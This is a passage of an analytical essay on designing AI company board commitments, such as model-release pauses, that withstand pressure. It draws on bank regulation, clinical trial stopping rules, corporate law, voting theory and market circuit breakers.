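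Directors who design their own commitment may make the same mistake, particularly if the executives it would restrain help to draft it. Unlike these savers and smokers, they will also face opponents who can hire lawyers or organise a petition.

### A rule that bound bank regulators

The American bank triggers are a closer comparison, because Congress imposed them on regulators who had given way before. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics accused regulators of letting failing banks stay open too long. The 1991 law sorts banks into five categories by their capital, which is roughly what a bank's owners would have left after paying its debts. As capital falls, regulators must take increasingly severe steps. If it falls to 2% of assets or less, they must generally close the bank within 90 days.

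The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the rule performed in the financial crisis. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 of them had failed, and each failure cost the government's deposit insurance fund money. Only 30 of the 569 were open and out of trouble.

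The rule was supposed to save the fund money by making regulators act early. But the median loss was almost as high at failed banks that had passed through the triggers (27.7% of assets) as at the 25 that had not (29.1%). After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the triggers seemed to cut losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review involving the central bank's inspector general, found that regulators had applied the rule appropriately. The rule's main weakness was that Congress had based it on capital, which often falls only after a bank's loans have gone bad, and by then the bank may be beyond rescue. At the end of 2007, bad loans were already about three times as common at banks that would later fail as at healthy ones.

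Regulators also had the power to act on evidence of trouble before the triggers required them to. More than 80% of the failed banks that GAO checked had been on a watch list, typically for 631 days before they failed. But in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or waited until the final days before a bank failed or reached a trigger.

The triggers did help when banks had to be closed. Federal regulators told GAO that the rule gave state officials a procedure to follow and enabled them to close banks despite "significant pressure to forbear". Officials are harder to lobby when they can say that the law requires a closure. The regulators' account is self-reported, but it is some of the best evidence that a preset rule can protect a decision from pressure.

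Congress and the regulators have been slow to correct the rule. In 2011, GAO recommended adding triggers based on other warning signs, such as risky loans, which regulators considered but did not adopt. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had strong capital measures in 2022 and failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost to the fund of $22.5 billion. In *Bank Supervision* (2024), GAO asked Congress to require the extra triggers, but Congress had not acted as of February 2026.

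An AI company could make the same error by tying a pause to a test that detects a dangerous capability only after the model already has it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a partial remedy for a hypothetical government AI project. Technical staff would have to report a capability at a much lower threshold than the one that triggers a pause, giving the project's leaders time to prepare. The banks' watch lists suggest, however, that someone must also be required to act on the early report.

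A lower threshold also causes more false alarms. GAO warns that regulators must weigh the harm of intervening in healthy banks against the harm of missing troubled ones. If a board pauses over several harmless models, people may not believe its next warning.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Doctors running a large trial face a similar problem when early results suggest that a treatment is working or doing harm. If they stop too soon, they may be reacting to chance, but if they carry on, they may be giving patients the worse treatment. Many trials therefore give the early results to a data monitoring committee, usually of three to eight people, most of them with no stake in the trial.

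Each extra look at the results is another chance to be misled. If a committee looks five times at a trial of a useless drug, and stops whenever the difference between the groups passes the usual 5% test of statistical significance, it will stop wrongly about 14% of the time. A stricter rule, often called Haybittle-Peto, requires a difference of at least three standard errors (a measure of how much a result varies by chance). With five looks, that rule gives a false alarm less than 1.4% of the time.

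The WOMAN-2 trial, which tested a drug against heavy bleeding after childbirth, used this rule as a guide. Under its plan, *Tranexamic acid for the prevention of postpartum bleeding in women with anaemia*, the committee could reveal early results to the trial's organisers only if they proved benefit or harm beyond reasonable doubt and were likely to change what doctors prescribed. The plan acknowledges that no purely mathematical rule can define such proof, so the committee had to use judgement, but it knew in advance roughly how strong the evidence should be.

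*Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, a cancer trial protocol, set firmer limits. The trial would end after its first 80 patients if fewer than half of those on the new treatment completed surgery, or if their rate of major complications was at least 20% higher. The organisers kept the final decision, but they had to tell the ethics committee if they rejected the committee's advice. A company could similarly let its board overrule a safety panel only if the board reports doing so to someone outside the company.

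The DAMOCLES study (Grant, Altman and colleagues, 2005, *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials*) looked at how these committees decide. Grant and colleagues reviewed published research, surveyed trials, interviewed experienced members and examined four committees that had faced difficult decisions. Committees usually decided by consensus and treated statistical rules as one consideration among several. Most people thought that committees should advise rather than decide, because the organisers are responsible for the trial. Grant and colleagues recommend that members meet early, agree on their roles and know in advance which decisions are open to them. They also think any payment should be too small to influence members' decisions, which would rule out most people who hold shares in the company they are judging.

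None of this proves that preset rules improve the decisions. Grant and colleagues listed how committees work, and which trials need one, among the subjects that still need research. Trial committees also normally keep early results confidential, so sponsors and investors often don't know there is a decision to fight over, an advantage that an AI board usually lacks.

### What the law lets directors promise

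Delaware law limits how tightly a board can bind itself, because directors generally cannot sign away their duty to reconsider a decision when circumstances change.

The best-known case is *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003). NCS, a struggling pharmacy company, had agreed to sell itself to Genesis. The agreement required NCS to put the sale to a stockholder vote even if its board came to oppose it, and two stockholders with a majority of the votes had promised to vote in favour. Omnicare then offered more than twice as much. NCS's directors withdrew their support for the first deal but could not cancel the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled three to two that the arrangement was unenforceable, partly because it lacked a "fiduciary out", a clause that lets directors withdraw if their duties require it.

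The two dissenting judges argued, in line with Schelling's reasoning, that NCS might have had no offer at all without the locked deal Genesis insisted on. When a court releases directors from a commitment that has become costly, later boards find it harder to make commitments that anyone believes. Later rulings weakened *Omnicare* by allowing majority stockholders to approve a deal in writing almost immediately after the board signs it.

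An earlier case, *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), may matter more for safety decisions. In it, the same court struck down a provision that stopped newly elected directors from removing a takeover defence for six months. It held that such a limit on a board's powers would have to be in the company's charter. A board resolution alone therefore probably cannot stop future directors from releasing a model for six months.

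In 2024 the Delaware legislature made it easier to bind a board by contract. A judge had ruled against an agreement that gave the founder of the investment bank Moelis a veto over many of its board's decisions. Within months the legislature passed an amendment that lets a company promise its stockholders not to take specified actions, or not to take them without someone's consent. A company could apparently use the amendment to give a safety-minded stockholder a veto over certain releases. But directors still owe their usual duties, and a court can examine whether they breached them by making or keeping the promise.

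At least four forms of commitment can survive these limits:

| Form | How it binds the board | How it can come undone |
|---|---|---|
| A term in the company's charter | The directors cannot remove it alone | The directors and the stockholders, who may both want the revenue, vote to amend it |
| A power held by an outsider, such as a trust | Someone else must agree before a release | The outsider gives way, or the company replaces them |
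| A contract with an exit clause | Breaking a promise to a customer, partner or stockholder costs money or requires notice | The company pays to leave, or the other side agrees to waive the promise |
| A statute | Directors or officials would break the law by ignoring it | The legislature changes it, or fails to update it when it stops working |

All four rely on people outside the board. A contract with an exit clause is the weakest on paper, but the clause makes the contract more likely to survive in court, and the contract can still make a reversal slow, expensive and visible. A statute is the strongest, though the bank triggers show that a flawed one can last a long time. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, Congress would use a statute to give the project's board legal authority to approve or block the training of new models.

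### Writing a reopening condition

A reopening condition states in advance what evidence would justify reconsidering a decision. It is meant to guard against escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a failing decision because of what has already been invested in it. It also lets directors tell opponents what evidence would justify reconsidering, instead of only refusing them.

Suppose a board withholds a model because tests suggest that it could help someone build a biological weapon. The board could announce that it will reconsider if two outside laboratories independently find that the model gives novices no significant help, if new safeguards block an agreed share of dangerous requests, or if a rival releases a model with the same capability. A petition or a fall in the share price would not count. An emergency exception could work like the one in the Philippine savings account,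 with an outsider checking the documents.

The condition should also include fixed dates for the board to review the evidence. Suppose directors who are right have a 10% chance of giving way at any one meeting. If they reopen the question on five successive days, and each day's risk is independent, the chance that they give way at least once is 41%. OpenAI's directors negotiated more or less continuously for five days. Fixed review dates give opponents fewer chances to wear the board down, but may also delay its response to genuine evidence.

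Directors can abuse a reopening condition by setting a standard that no evidence could meet, or one so vague that any setback satisfies it. They will also be tempted to decide for themselves whether the evidence is good enough when they badly want a particular answer. Clinical trials avoid some of these problems by having one group assess the evidence and another make the decision. A board could likewise ask an outside panel to rule on whether the condition has been met, then decide what to do next itself.

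### When pressure carries information

If nearly everyone who works at a company thinks the board has made a mistake, they may be right. Employees know the product, the managers and one another far better than part-time directors do. The mathematics of voting can also make their agreement look overwhelming. If 701 employees judge a question independently, each with only a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time. On this view, a board that refuses to treat a staff letter as evidence ignores its best information.

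The calculation assumes that people judge independently, but those who sign a public letter influence one another, as OpenAI's staff did. The board should ask how much more likely the letter would be if the board's decision were wrong than if it were right.

Suppose the directors are 70% sure their decision is right. If staff would write such a letter 90% of the time when the board is wrong and 80% of the time when it is right, the letter should lower the directors' confidence only to 67%. If staff would write it only 20% of the time when the board is right, confidence should fall to 34%, even if the number of signatures is the same.

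A board can try to find out whether employees' opposition reflects evidence or pressure. An anonymous survey would remove some of the pressure to conform, as the partitions did in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. Directors could give more weight to employees who speak against their own financial interest, or who know the disputed facts at first hand. They could also ask the signatories for evidence, and treat new evidence, but not the number of signatures alone, as grounds for reopening the decision.

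This reply has limits. Employees may be right without being able to prove it, or confidentiality agreements may prevent them from sharing what they know. A board also cannot list in advance every kind of evidence that might matter, so a strict condition for reopening a decision will sometimes exclude a fact that should have changed the board's mind. Numbers are also evidence about some questions, such as whether a company can function without its chief executive.

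The hardest case is a threat that would defeat the purpose of the decision if carried out, like the OpenAI staff's threat to continue their work at Microsoft. If directors reopen the decision because of such a threat, any group large enough to make one can force them to reconsider. The directors could insist on evidence that people are actually leaving, such as signed contracts with the new employer. That would expose a bluff, but if the threat was real, the company might lose people it could not get back.

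## Which voting rules make a decision harder to overturn?

Once a board reopens a decision, the result depends partly on how many votes are needed to undo it. Under simple majority voting, three directors out of five can adopt a pause in March, and a different group of three can lift it in April. A supermajority rule requires more votes than a simple majority, such as four out of five. A decision's adoption threshold is the number of votes needed to make it, and its reversal threshold is the number needed to undo it.

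Suppose a five-member board requires four votes for any major safety decision. Two directors can then keep an existing pause on a training run, because their opponents have only three votes, but two directors can also block a new pause. Messner and Polborn (2012) define a supermajority rule as one that requires more than a simple majority to change the status quo. Such a rule therefore protects whatever is already happening, which at an AI company is usually development.

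To protect pauses in particular, a board could let three directors start one but require four to lift it. The wording of the pause matters as much as these thresholds. If the pause expires on 1 June unless the board renews it, development resumes by default on that date, and the directors who want to continue the pause need the votes.

Messner and Polborn study a choice between carrying out an irreversible project now and waiting for a second vote, when people will know better how the project affects them. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is irreversible because anyone can copy them. If the board withholds them, it can still vote again later. That is a reason to require more votes to publish than to withhold, although waiting also has drawbacks.

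### How a higher threshold creates commitment

*Committees with supermajority voting yield commitment with flexibility* (Dal Bó, 2006) showed how a voting rule can have the same effect as Rogoff's cautious central banker. In the model, a large committee of randomly chosen members votes on policy after seeing a shock to the economy. Some members are more willing than others to abandon the original plan. Under simple majority voting, the member in the middle decides, and that member is subject to time inconsistency. A supermajority rule makes a more cautious member decisive, because a change now needs that member's agreement too. But after a large enough shock, even that member will agree to change the policy.

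In the earlier example, a board resolved in January to pause in June. The pause costs 60, and a release does an expected harm of 40. Suppose the pause begins automatically if the safeguards aren't ready, and the directors then vote on whether to lift it. The five directors count the harm at 1, 1.2, 1.4, 2 and 4 times its true value, or 40, 48, 56, 80 and 160. Three of them put the harm below 60, so they would rather release the model than pause.

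The managers can safely ignore the pause if three votes can lift it. Requiring four votes makes the pause hold and gives the managers a reason to get the safeguards ready. If a rival's release then cuts the expected harm to 20, the directors see harms of 20, 24, 28, 40 and 80, so four of them vote to lift the pause. A rule requiring all five votes would have let one very cautious director keep the pause in place.

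The four-vote rule works badly if the pause doesn't begin automatically. If new tests raised the expected harm to 45, three directors would think a pause worthwhile, but starting it would take four votes. *Supermajority voting rules* (2002), an earlier version of Dal Bó's paper, says explicitly that the commitment comes from this bias towards the status quo.

In Dal Bó's model, the best threshold is higher when the temptation to abandon the plan is stronger. It is also higher when members think alike, because a slightly cautious member then differs little from the one in the middle. It is lower when the economy is volatile, because the committee will more often have good reason to change course. AI is also volatile, which counts against a very high threshold. A simple majority works best for decisions that involve no time inconsistency, so a board has no reason to apply a supermajority rule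 to everything it does.

The status quo and disagreement among members also matter in other models. In *Committees as substitutes for commitment*, a policy stays in force until the committee agrees on another. A decision-maker who could not credibly keep to a policy alone can do so by joining a committee, if its members have different preferences and the decision-maker keeps strong control of the agenda. Arawatari and Ono (2026), in *Optimal Supermajority Threshold for Suspending Fiscal Rules*, study a rule closer to a reversal threshold. In their model, a governing party that may soon lose power wants to borrow for its favourite spending, but a spending rule prevents this unless parliament votes to suspend it. They find that a simple majority is too low a threshold for suspension.

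### Five directors under pressure

Dal Bó's members are tempted, but nobody threatens them. To see what a higher reversal threshold does under pressure, suppose that a board of five has made a sound decision and that each director gives way with probability 0.4, whatever the others do. The probability that at least four give way is

5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.09.

The probability that at least three directors give way is 0.32, and requiring a fourth vote to overturn the decision removes nearly three quarters of that risk. But pressure rarely reaches directors separately. Suppose that in half of crises each director gives way with probability 0.8, and in the other half nobody does. Each director's overall probability of giving way is still 0.4, but requiring a fourth vote now reduces the risk much less.

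The higher threshold also makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose the decision was wrong, and each director separately recognises this with probability 0.7.

| Probability that the board reverses its decision | Three votes needed | Four votes needed | Five votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound decision, directors under separate pressure | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sound decision, directors under shared pressure | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
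| Mistaken decision, directors recognise it separately | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

If wrongly keeping a decision is as harmful as wrongly abandoning it, and directors face separate pressures, requiring four votes instead of three to overturn the decision is worthwhile when the original decision is more than 57% likely to be right. If directors share the same pressure, it must be more than 75% likely to be right. OpenAI's directors in 2023 faced the same staff letter, investors and offer from Microsoft, so a board in their position should expect something closer to shared pressure. The board could make the pressure less shared by choosing directors who depend on different people for their income and reputation.

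Evidence can also reach all the directors together. If two outside laboratories publish the same clear result, most directors will probably accept it at once, and a four-vote threshold will barely delay the correction. The threshold does more damage when the evidence is ambiguous or only one or two directors understand it.

The last row of the table applies to adoption too. If a model is dangerous and each director recognises this with probability 0.7, the board adopts a pause with probability 0.84 under a three-vote rule and 0.53 under a four-vote rule. But if a model is harmless and each director mistakenly thinks it dangerous with probability 0.3, the board adopts a needless pause with probability 0.16 under the three-vote rule and 0.03 under the four-vote rule. A board that makes pauses easy to start and hard to lift will therefore start more needless pauses and find them harder to end.

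### Buying votes with promises nobody has to keep

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) shows that bribing a group of voters can cost nothing, although it seems that bribing five people should cost more than bribing one. In the paper's example, three neighbours own a green space that a developer wants to buy cheaply and cover with houses. The sale needs two votes, and all three neighbours oppose it.

Suppose the sale would cost each neighbour $100,000. The developer promises each of them $101,000, but only if that neighbour's yes vote is pivotal, meaning it changes the outcome. The table shows what one neighbour would gain or lose.

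| How the other two vote | If this neighbour votes no | If this neighbour votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | $0 |
| One yes, one no | $0 | +$1,000 |
| Both yes | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |

Voting yes is never worse and sometimes slightly better, so all three vote yes. The sale passes three to none, so no single vote was pivotal. The developer therefore pays nothing without breaking any promise, and the neighbours are left $300,000 worse off.

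The same trick works on a committee of any size and under any voting rule short of unanimity. The key condition in Dal Bó (2007) is that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. An investor could do this without offering cash, for example by promising a seat on the next board to whichever director casts the deciding vote.

The neighbours can't protect themselves just by promising each other to vote no. The developer can add to the offer a tiny payment for yes votes that aren't pivotal, and each neighbour then gains by breaking the promise. Binding agreements do help, such as one that makes anyone who votes yes compensate the others. It also helps to have some members who can't be bribed. If one of five directors is incorruptible and a reversal takes four votes, the other four must all agree, so each of them is pivotal and an outsider seeking the reversal has to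 pay all four. A four-vote threshold and one incorruptible director together protect a board better than either would alone.

Outsiders may not be able to make such intricate offers. If the developer can pay only for individual yes votes, and everyone knows what the sale would cost each neighbour, she must fully compensate two of them, which costs $200,000. But *Buying voters* (2024) shows that simple bribes can be cheap when each member's loss is known only to her. Suppose each member of a three-member committee has a loss that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A member who expects the others to accept bribes thinks her own vote is unlikely to matter, so she will sell it for less than her loss. A bribe of slightly more than 8/27 (about 0.30) each is enough to ensure that all three accept. The outsider pays about 0.89 in total, while the members' combined losses average 1.5.

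### Secret votes, larger panels and threats

A secret ballot stops the developer from paying for pivotal votes, because she can't see who voted which way. In Dal Bó's example, this raises her cost from nothing to just over $200,000, because she can pay only for the overall result and must make two neighbours want that result.

Public voting has a different advantage, since members may not want to be seen supporting a bad project. But when the damage to their reputations is small, secret voting can still make the decision more expensive to buy. Suppose being seen to vote yes costs each member $20,000 in reputation. With public votes, the outsider can win by paying each of the three members $20,000, or $60,000 in total. With secret votes, the public can blame only the committee as a whole, and winning costs about $240,000. If the damage is $300,000 each, winning costs $800,000 either way, and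 public voting has the further benefit of showing which members to replace.

Dal Bó's argument favours secret voting unless observers are well informed and can hold members to account. At an AI company, many observers may want the safety decision undone and would punish the directors who voted to keep it. A secret ballot would protect those directors, but votes are difficult to keep secret on a small board. OpenAI announced no tally when it dismissed Altman, but anyone who knew the board could work out who had voted to dismiss him.

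A board can also rely on a separate panel to approve its riskiest releases. *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) analyzes how large such a panel should be if its only purpose is to resist bribery. In its model, approval must be unanimous, and every member already knows whether the project is good, so extra members add no information. Each new member is one more person who must be bribed, and makes it more likely that the panel includes someone hard to corrupt.

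Let *v* be what the outsider gains from approval, and suppose the project's value to society is equally likely to be anything from −*S* to *S*. Let *μ* measure how much an average member can be swayed by a bribe. If susceptibility follows an exponential distribution, in which most members are fairly honest and a few are very corruptible, the smallest panel that deters bribery has

√(μv/S)

members, rounded up. In one of Name-Correa and Yildirim's examples, *μ* is 25 and *v* equals *S*, so the panel needs five. If the outsider's stake were four times as large, it would need ten.

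A smaller panel can be enough if its members' names are secret, because the outsider doesn't know whom to bribe. In the same example, one anonymous member is enough if drawn from a pool of at least 25 experts. Requiring members to justify their approval in writing also helps, because a bad project is harder to defend and the bribe has to be large enough to make up for the extra effort. An AI company can't easily hide who its directors are, but it could keep the names of some technical reviewers confidential until after they decide.

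Threats are harder to deter than bribes. An outsider who offers a bribe must pay it if the project passes, but one who makes a threat has to carry it out only if the project fails. If the outsider in the example can threaten the panel with as much harm as the outsider stands to gain, the formula gives eight members rather than five.

In *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003), politicians who want to be re-elected choose good policies until pressure groups gain the ability to harass them. Even honest and able leaders may then choose bad ones. Dal Bó and Di Tella's remedy is to make pressure harder to apply. For a company, that might mean paying directors' legal costs and protecting them from the kind of harassment Market Basket's directors suffered in 2025.

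*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) analyzes bribes and threats together and argues that when punishment makes office less attractive, able people have less reason to seek it. Punishing one board could therefore weaken later ones, if good candidates see what happened and decline to serve.

### Is unanimity safer still?

Requiring a unanimous vote to release a dangerous model defeats the developer's free bribe, but it can also make the votes less informative. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models a jury that must be unanimous to convict. A juror who thinks strategically knows that her vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, they have probably seen evidence of guilt, which may outweigh her own doubts. When every juror reasons this way, the jury can convict many innocent people and acquit many guilty ones.

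The same thing can happen to five directors who must all approve a release. Suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, each director has separate evidence that is right 80% of the time, and they vote without talking. One director's evidence indicates that the model is dangerous, which on its own makes the odds 4 to 1 that it is. But if her four colleagues have all seen favourable evidence, the combined odds are 64 to 1 that the model is safe, so she may as well approve it.

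She can't follow this reasoning every time, because if everyone did, an approval would reveal nothing. In the voting model's equilibrium, where nobody gains by voting differently, directors with unfavourable evidence still approve the release about 56% of the time. Unanimity then lets through 11% of dangerous models and blocks 37% of safe ones, while under simple majority voting both figures are 6%. If everyone had voted on their own evidence, unanimity would have let through about one dangerous model in 3,000.

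This assumes that the directors release any model that is more likely to be safe than dangerous. If they insist on being 90% sure that a model is safe, a dangerous model gets through only about 0.5% of the time, so Feddersen and Pesendorfer's warning matters less for a very cautious board.

Directors also talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds to the model discussion among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial when they can't agree. Under fairly general conditions, jurors then vote honestly and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

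*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules in laboratory groups whose members had either shared or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the rules produced different results, much as theory predicts. The differences shrank considerably when members could talk, and groups did better under every rule. If a board talks freely, its voting threshold may therefore affect the quality of its judgement less than the theory suggests. However, these experiments covered conflicts inside a group, not threats from outsiders.

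Researchers have studied juries more closely than almost any other small group that votes. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) found 206 studies of deliberating juries, real or mock, from 1955 to 1999. Interest in the voting rule grew after 1972, when the US Supreme Court allowed states to accept non-unanimous verdicts, a ruling it overturned in 2020. According to a research summary from EBSCO, later studies confirmed that majority verdicts shorten deliberation and produce fewer hung juries, but also found that they make deliberation worse, probably because a majority with enough votes can stop listening to dissenters. On a five-member board, a four-vote rule would give three directors who want to release a model a reason to listen to the other two.

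A court can retry a defendant after a hung jury, but a board that can't agree leaves the status quo in place. If lifting a pause requires a unanimous vote, one stubborn director can keep it going for as long as he stays on the board.

### When opponents change the directors

All these calculations assume that the same people stay on the board. Suppose lifting a pause requires four of five votes, and three directors want to lift it. If one of the other two resigns under pressure and appointments need only a simple majority, the three can fill the empty seat with someone who agrees with them and get their fourth vote.

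How a board counts its votes can also matter. If lifting the pause requires four-fifths of the directors present, three members of a five-person board could lift it when the other two are absent, provided three is a quorum. Requiring four votes regardless of attendance prevents this, but then the board can't lift the pause while two seats are empty.

Opponents can also try to change the voting rule itself. If an ordinary majority can amend the voting rules, three directors can abolish the four-vote requirement and lift the pause on the same day. The 2002 version of Dal Bó's paper offers its theory as an explanation of why countries typically require a supermajority to change their constitutions. A board would need the same protection for its voting rule, its membership and the way it fills vacancies.

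Voting thresholds also cannot stop directors from negotiating away their own seats, as OpenAI's directors did. Long terms and limits on removal, like those at the Federal Reserve, make directors harder to dismiss but cannot stop them from resigning. A board could name replacements in advance or, when a supporter of a decision resigns, let the remaining supporters choose the replacement. Either arrangement would make resignations less useful to opponents, but it would also let a small group of directors keep control after most of the people who appointed them had lost confidence in their judgement.

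## Do waiting periods protect a decision or give opponents time to organise?

A waiting period sets how soon directors can act. A board considering withholding a model could put a fixed delay in any of three places. It could deliberate for a month before voting, vote in March for a ban that begins in April, or ban the release immediately and allow no vote on lifting the ban for 30 days.

A delay before the decision gives directors time to check evidence and find allies, which helps the board as long as its opponents don't find out. A delay between announcement and effect lets staff and customers adapt, but it also lets opponents campaign while nothing has changed and a reversal would be easy. A delay before any reversal is meant to keep directors from giving way when the pressure is at its worst. It helps if the pressure fades, but gives opponents longer to recruit if the pressure is still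 building.

### Does waiting cool people down?

Some of the best-known evidence on cooling-off periods comes from American gun laws. Many states have made handgun buyers wait, typically for two to seven days, before collecting their weapon. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared changes in gun deaths between 1970 and 2014 in states that adopted a waiting period with changes in other states. It estimated that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17%, with no significant change in killings by other means. The effect on gun suicides was smaller and did not appear in every version of the analysis.

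States that choose to adopt a waiting period may differ from those that don't. But a 1994 federal law imposed a five-day wait on 19 states, and the estimate for that episode was also 17%. The same law required background checks, so Luca and colleagues had to separate the effect of the checks statistically from that of the wait.

*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, a later analysis, estimated that from the fifth year after a law took effect, waiting periods lowered firearm homicides by only 1%, with a 95% range from a 13% fall to a 14% rise. For all firearm deaths, it estimated a 5% fall and an 86% probability that waiting periods reduce deaths at all. A few days' delay probably does prevent some impulsive acts, but the 17% figure may be much too high.

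An angry gun buyer also usually acts alone, and nobody spends the five days persuading him to stay angry. Employees who oppose a board have colleagues, managers and investors who may do exactly that. Suppose 300 of a company's 770 employees support a petition. Each day a fraction *c* of the supporters lose interest, and a fraction *r* of everyone else joins. Support then moves towards

r / (r + c)

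of the staff. If *c* is 20% and *r* is 5%, support falls to about 173 people after a week and eventually to 154. If the two rates are the other way round, it rises to about 574 after a week and eventually to 616. On this model, delay helps the board only if the revolt is already bigger than it would eventually become. OpenAI's staff letter was still growing quickly on the day it came out, and opposition at the University of Virginia grew for most of the 16 days before the board gave way.

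A ban on early reversal also lets directors tell investors who keep calling that no vote is possible until the period ends. But given the *Quickturn* ruling, the ban would probably have to be in the company's charter, and it would need an exception that lets the board reopen the decision if new evidence appears.

Directors can be hasty too. In *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* (Bowman, 2002), 118 groups of three students tried to solve a hidden profile, this time a choice between two drugs. Some groups had a stopwatch and could win a cash prize if they were among the fastest to answer correctly. The others could win the prize for a correct answer at any speed. The hurried groups talked for less than four minutes on average, and 16 of 60 (27%) chose the better drug. The unhurried groups talked for about 12 minutes, and 26 of 58 (45%) chose it.

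| What members had during the discussion | Hurried groups correct | Unhurried groups correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only their memory | 19% | 20% |
| Their notes | 23% | 45% |
| Notes that marked the facts only they knew | 43% | 71% |

Extra time seems to have done little for groups that relied on memory, but there were too few groups to be sure that its benefit differed between conditions. Hurried groups with marked notes did about as well as unhurried groups with ordinary notes. A board with only a weekend to decide might therefore make up for some of the lost time if someone tells each director which facts the others haven't seen.

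Bowman had expected the opposite, because a 1999 experiment by Kelly and Karau suggested that time pressure could sometimes help groups with this kind of task. The published version, *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (2012), reports that when groups had notes, they concentrated on facts that only one member knew, especially if they weren't in a hurry.

### Time to consider a takeover offer

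AI companies use tender offers to buy shares from their staff. A bidder can also use one to take over a company, by offering to buy shares directly from its shareholders. In the 1960s, shareholders often had to respond to takeover offers quickly and with little information. Congress passed the Williams Act in 1968 partly to give them time to think. The Act is probably the closest legal parallel to protection against a rush by staff or investors.

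A takeover bid can start a rush to sell. Suppose 100 people each own one share, worth $12 if the company stays independent. A bidder offers $11 each for the first 51 shares to arrive, and everyone expects the other 49 to be worth only $8 once the bidder is in control. The shareholders would do best if they all refused. But anyone who expects the others to sell will hurry to get $11 rather than be left with a share worth $8.

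The Williams Act and the rules made under it slow this race in three ways. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Regulation 14E* generally requires a bidder to keep an offer open for at least 20 business days. Shareholders who accept can change their minds during a set period. If shareholders offer more shares than the bidder wants to buy, the bidder must buy the same proportion of each person's offered shares instead of favouring those who accepted first.

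These rules remove the advantage of accepting early, but people may still accept for fear of being left behind. If all 100 people in the example accept, each sells 51% of a share at $11 and keeps 49% at $8, for a total of about $9.53. Anyone who refuses while the rest accept has a share worth $8, so accepting still makes sense. The delay is useful mainly because it gives the company's board time to explain why shareholders should refuse, or another bidder time to offer more. Critics have complained that longer minimum periods also help managers fend off bidders.

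A board has some control over the terms on which employees leave, even though OpenAI's board could not have made Microsoft keep its job offer open for 20 days or made the letter's organisers let people withdraw their names. It could promise that anyone who resigns in the next month will get the same severance pay, and the same chance to sell shares, as someone who resigns today. Staff would then have less reason to decide before they had seen the evidence. The board might lose more people in the end, though, because the promise also makes leaving easier.

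In April 2026 SEC officials halved the minimum time that certain cash tender offers must stay open, to 10 business days. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Reduces Minimum Equity Tender Offer Period to 10 Business Days* (2026), the old period allowed time to send out paper documents, and a long wait exposes both sides to swings in the market. A takeover qualifies for the shorter period only if the target company has agreed to the deal and publishes its response to shareholders by the end of the first business day. If a rival bid appears, the original offer must stay open for at least 20 business days (SEC, 2026). A board could similarly use short waiting periods for routine decisions and longer ones when there is a serious dispute.

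Private companies that buy back their own shares for cash can also use the 10-day period, so an AI company could complete a staff share sale in two weeks. This leaves less time for a safety decision to disrupt the sale.

### The rush before a pause

Sometimes people rush because they know a pause is coming. Many stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a large fall in prices. China introduced one in January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main share index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day at 7%. On 7 January it closed the markets for the second time that week, less than half an hour after they opened. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said the circuit breaker had not been the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

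*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how such a rule can backfire. Investors dislike holding shares that they may be unable to sell, so they sell before the halt. Their sales push prices closer to the trigger, which gives others a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. China's two triggers were also only two percentage points apart, so investors knew after the first halt that a small further fall would shut the market for the day.

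The evidence from the United States is more mixed. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, American markets fell by 7% on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. WFE, a trade body for stock exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. Exchanges run these circuit breakers, so neither body is neutral. But *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also found that the halts helped overall, although prices swung more just after trading resumed.

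Chen and colleagues looked instead at trading in stock-index futures between 2013 and 2020. They found that prices became more volatile and trading increased as the market approached a trigger, even on days when it never reached one. A halt could cause a rush beforehand and still calm people once it began, so the American findings conflict less than they appear to. The design probably matters as well. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen argues that setting a trigger too tightly for a volatile market will make that market more fragile. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a newer study of the two days in January 2016, found that the halts failed to stabilise prices.

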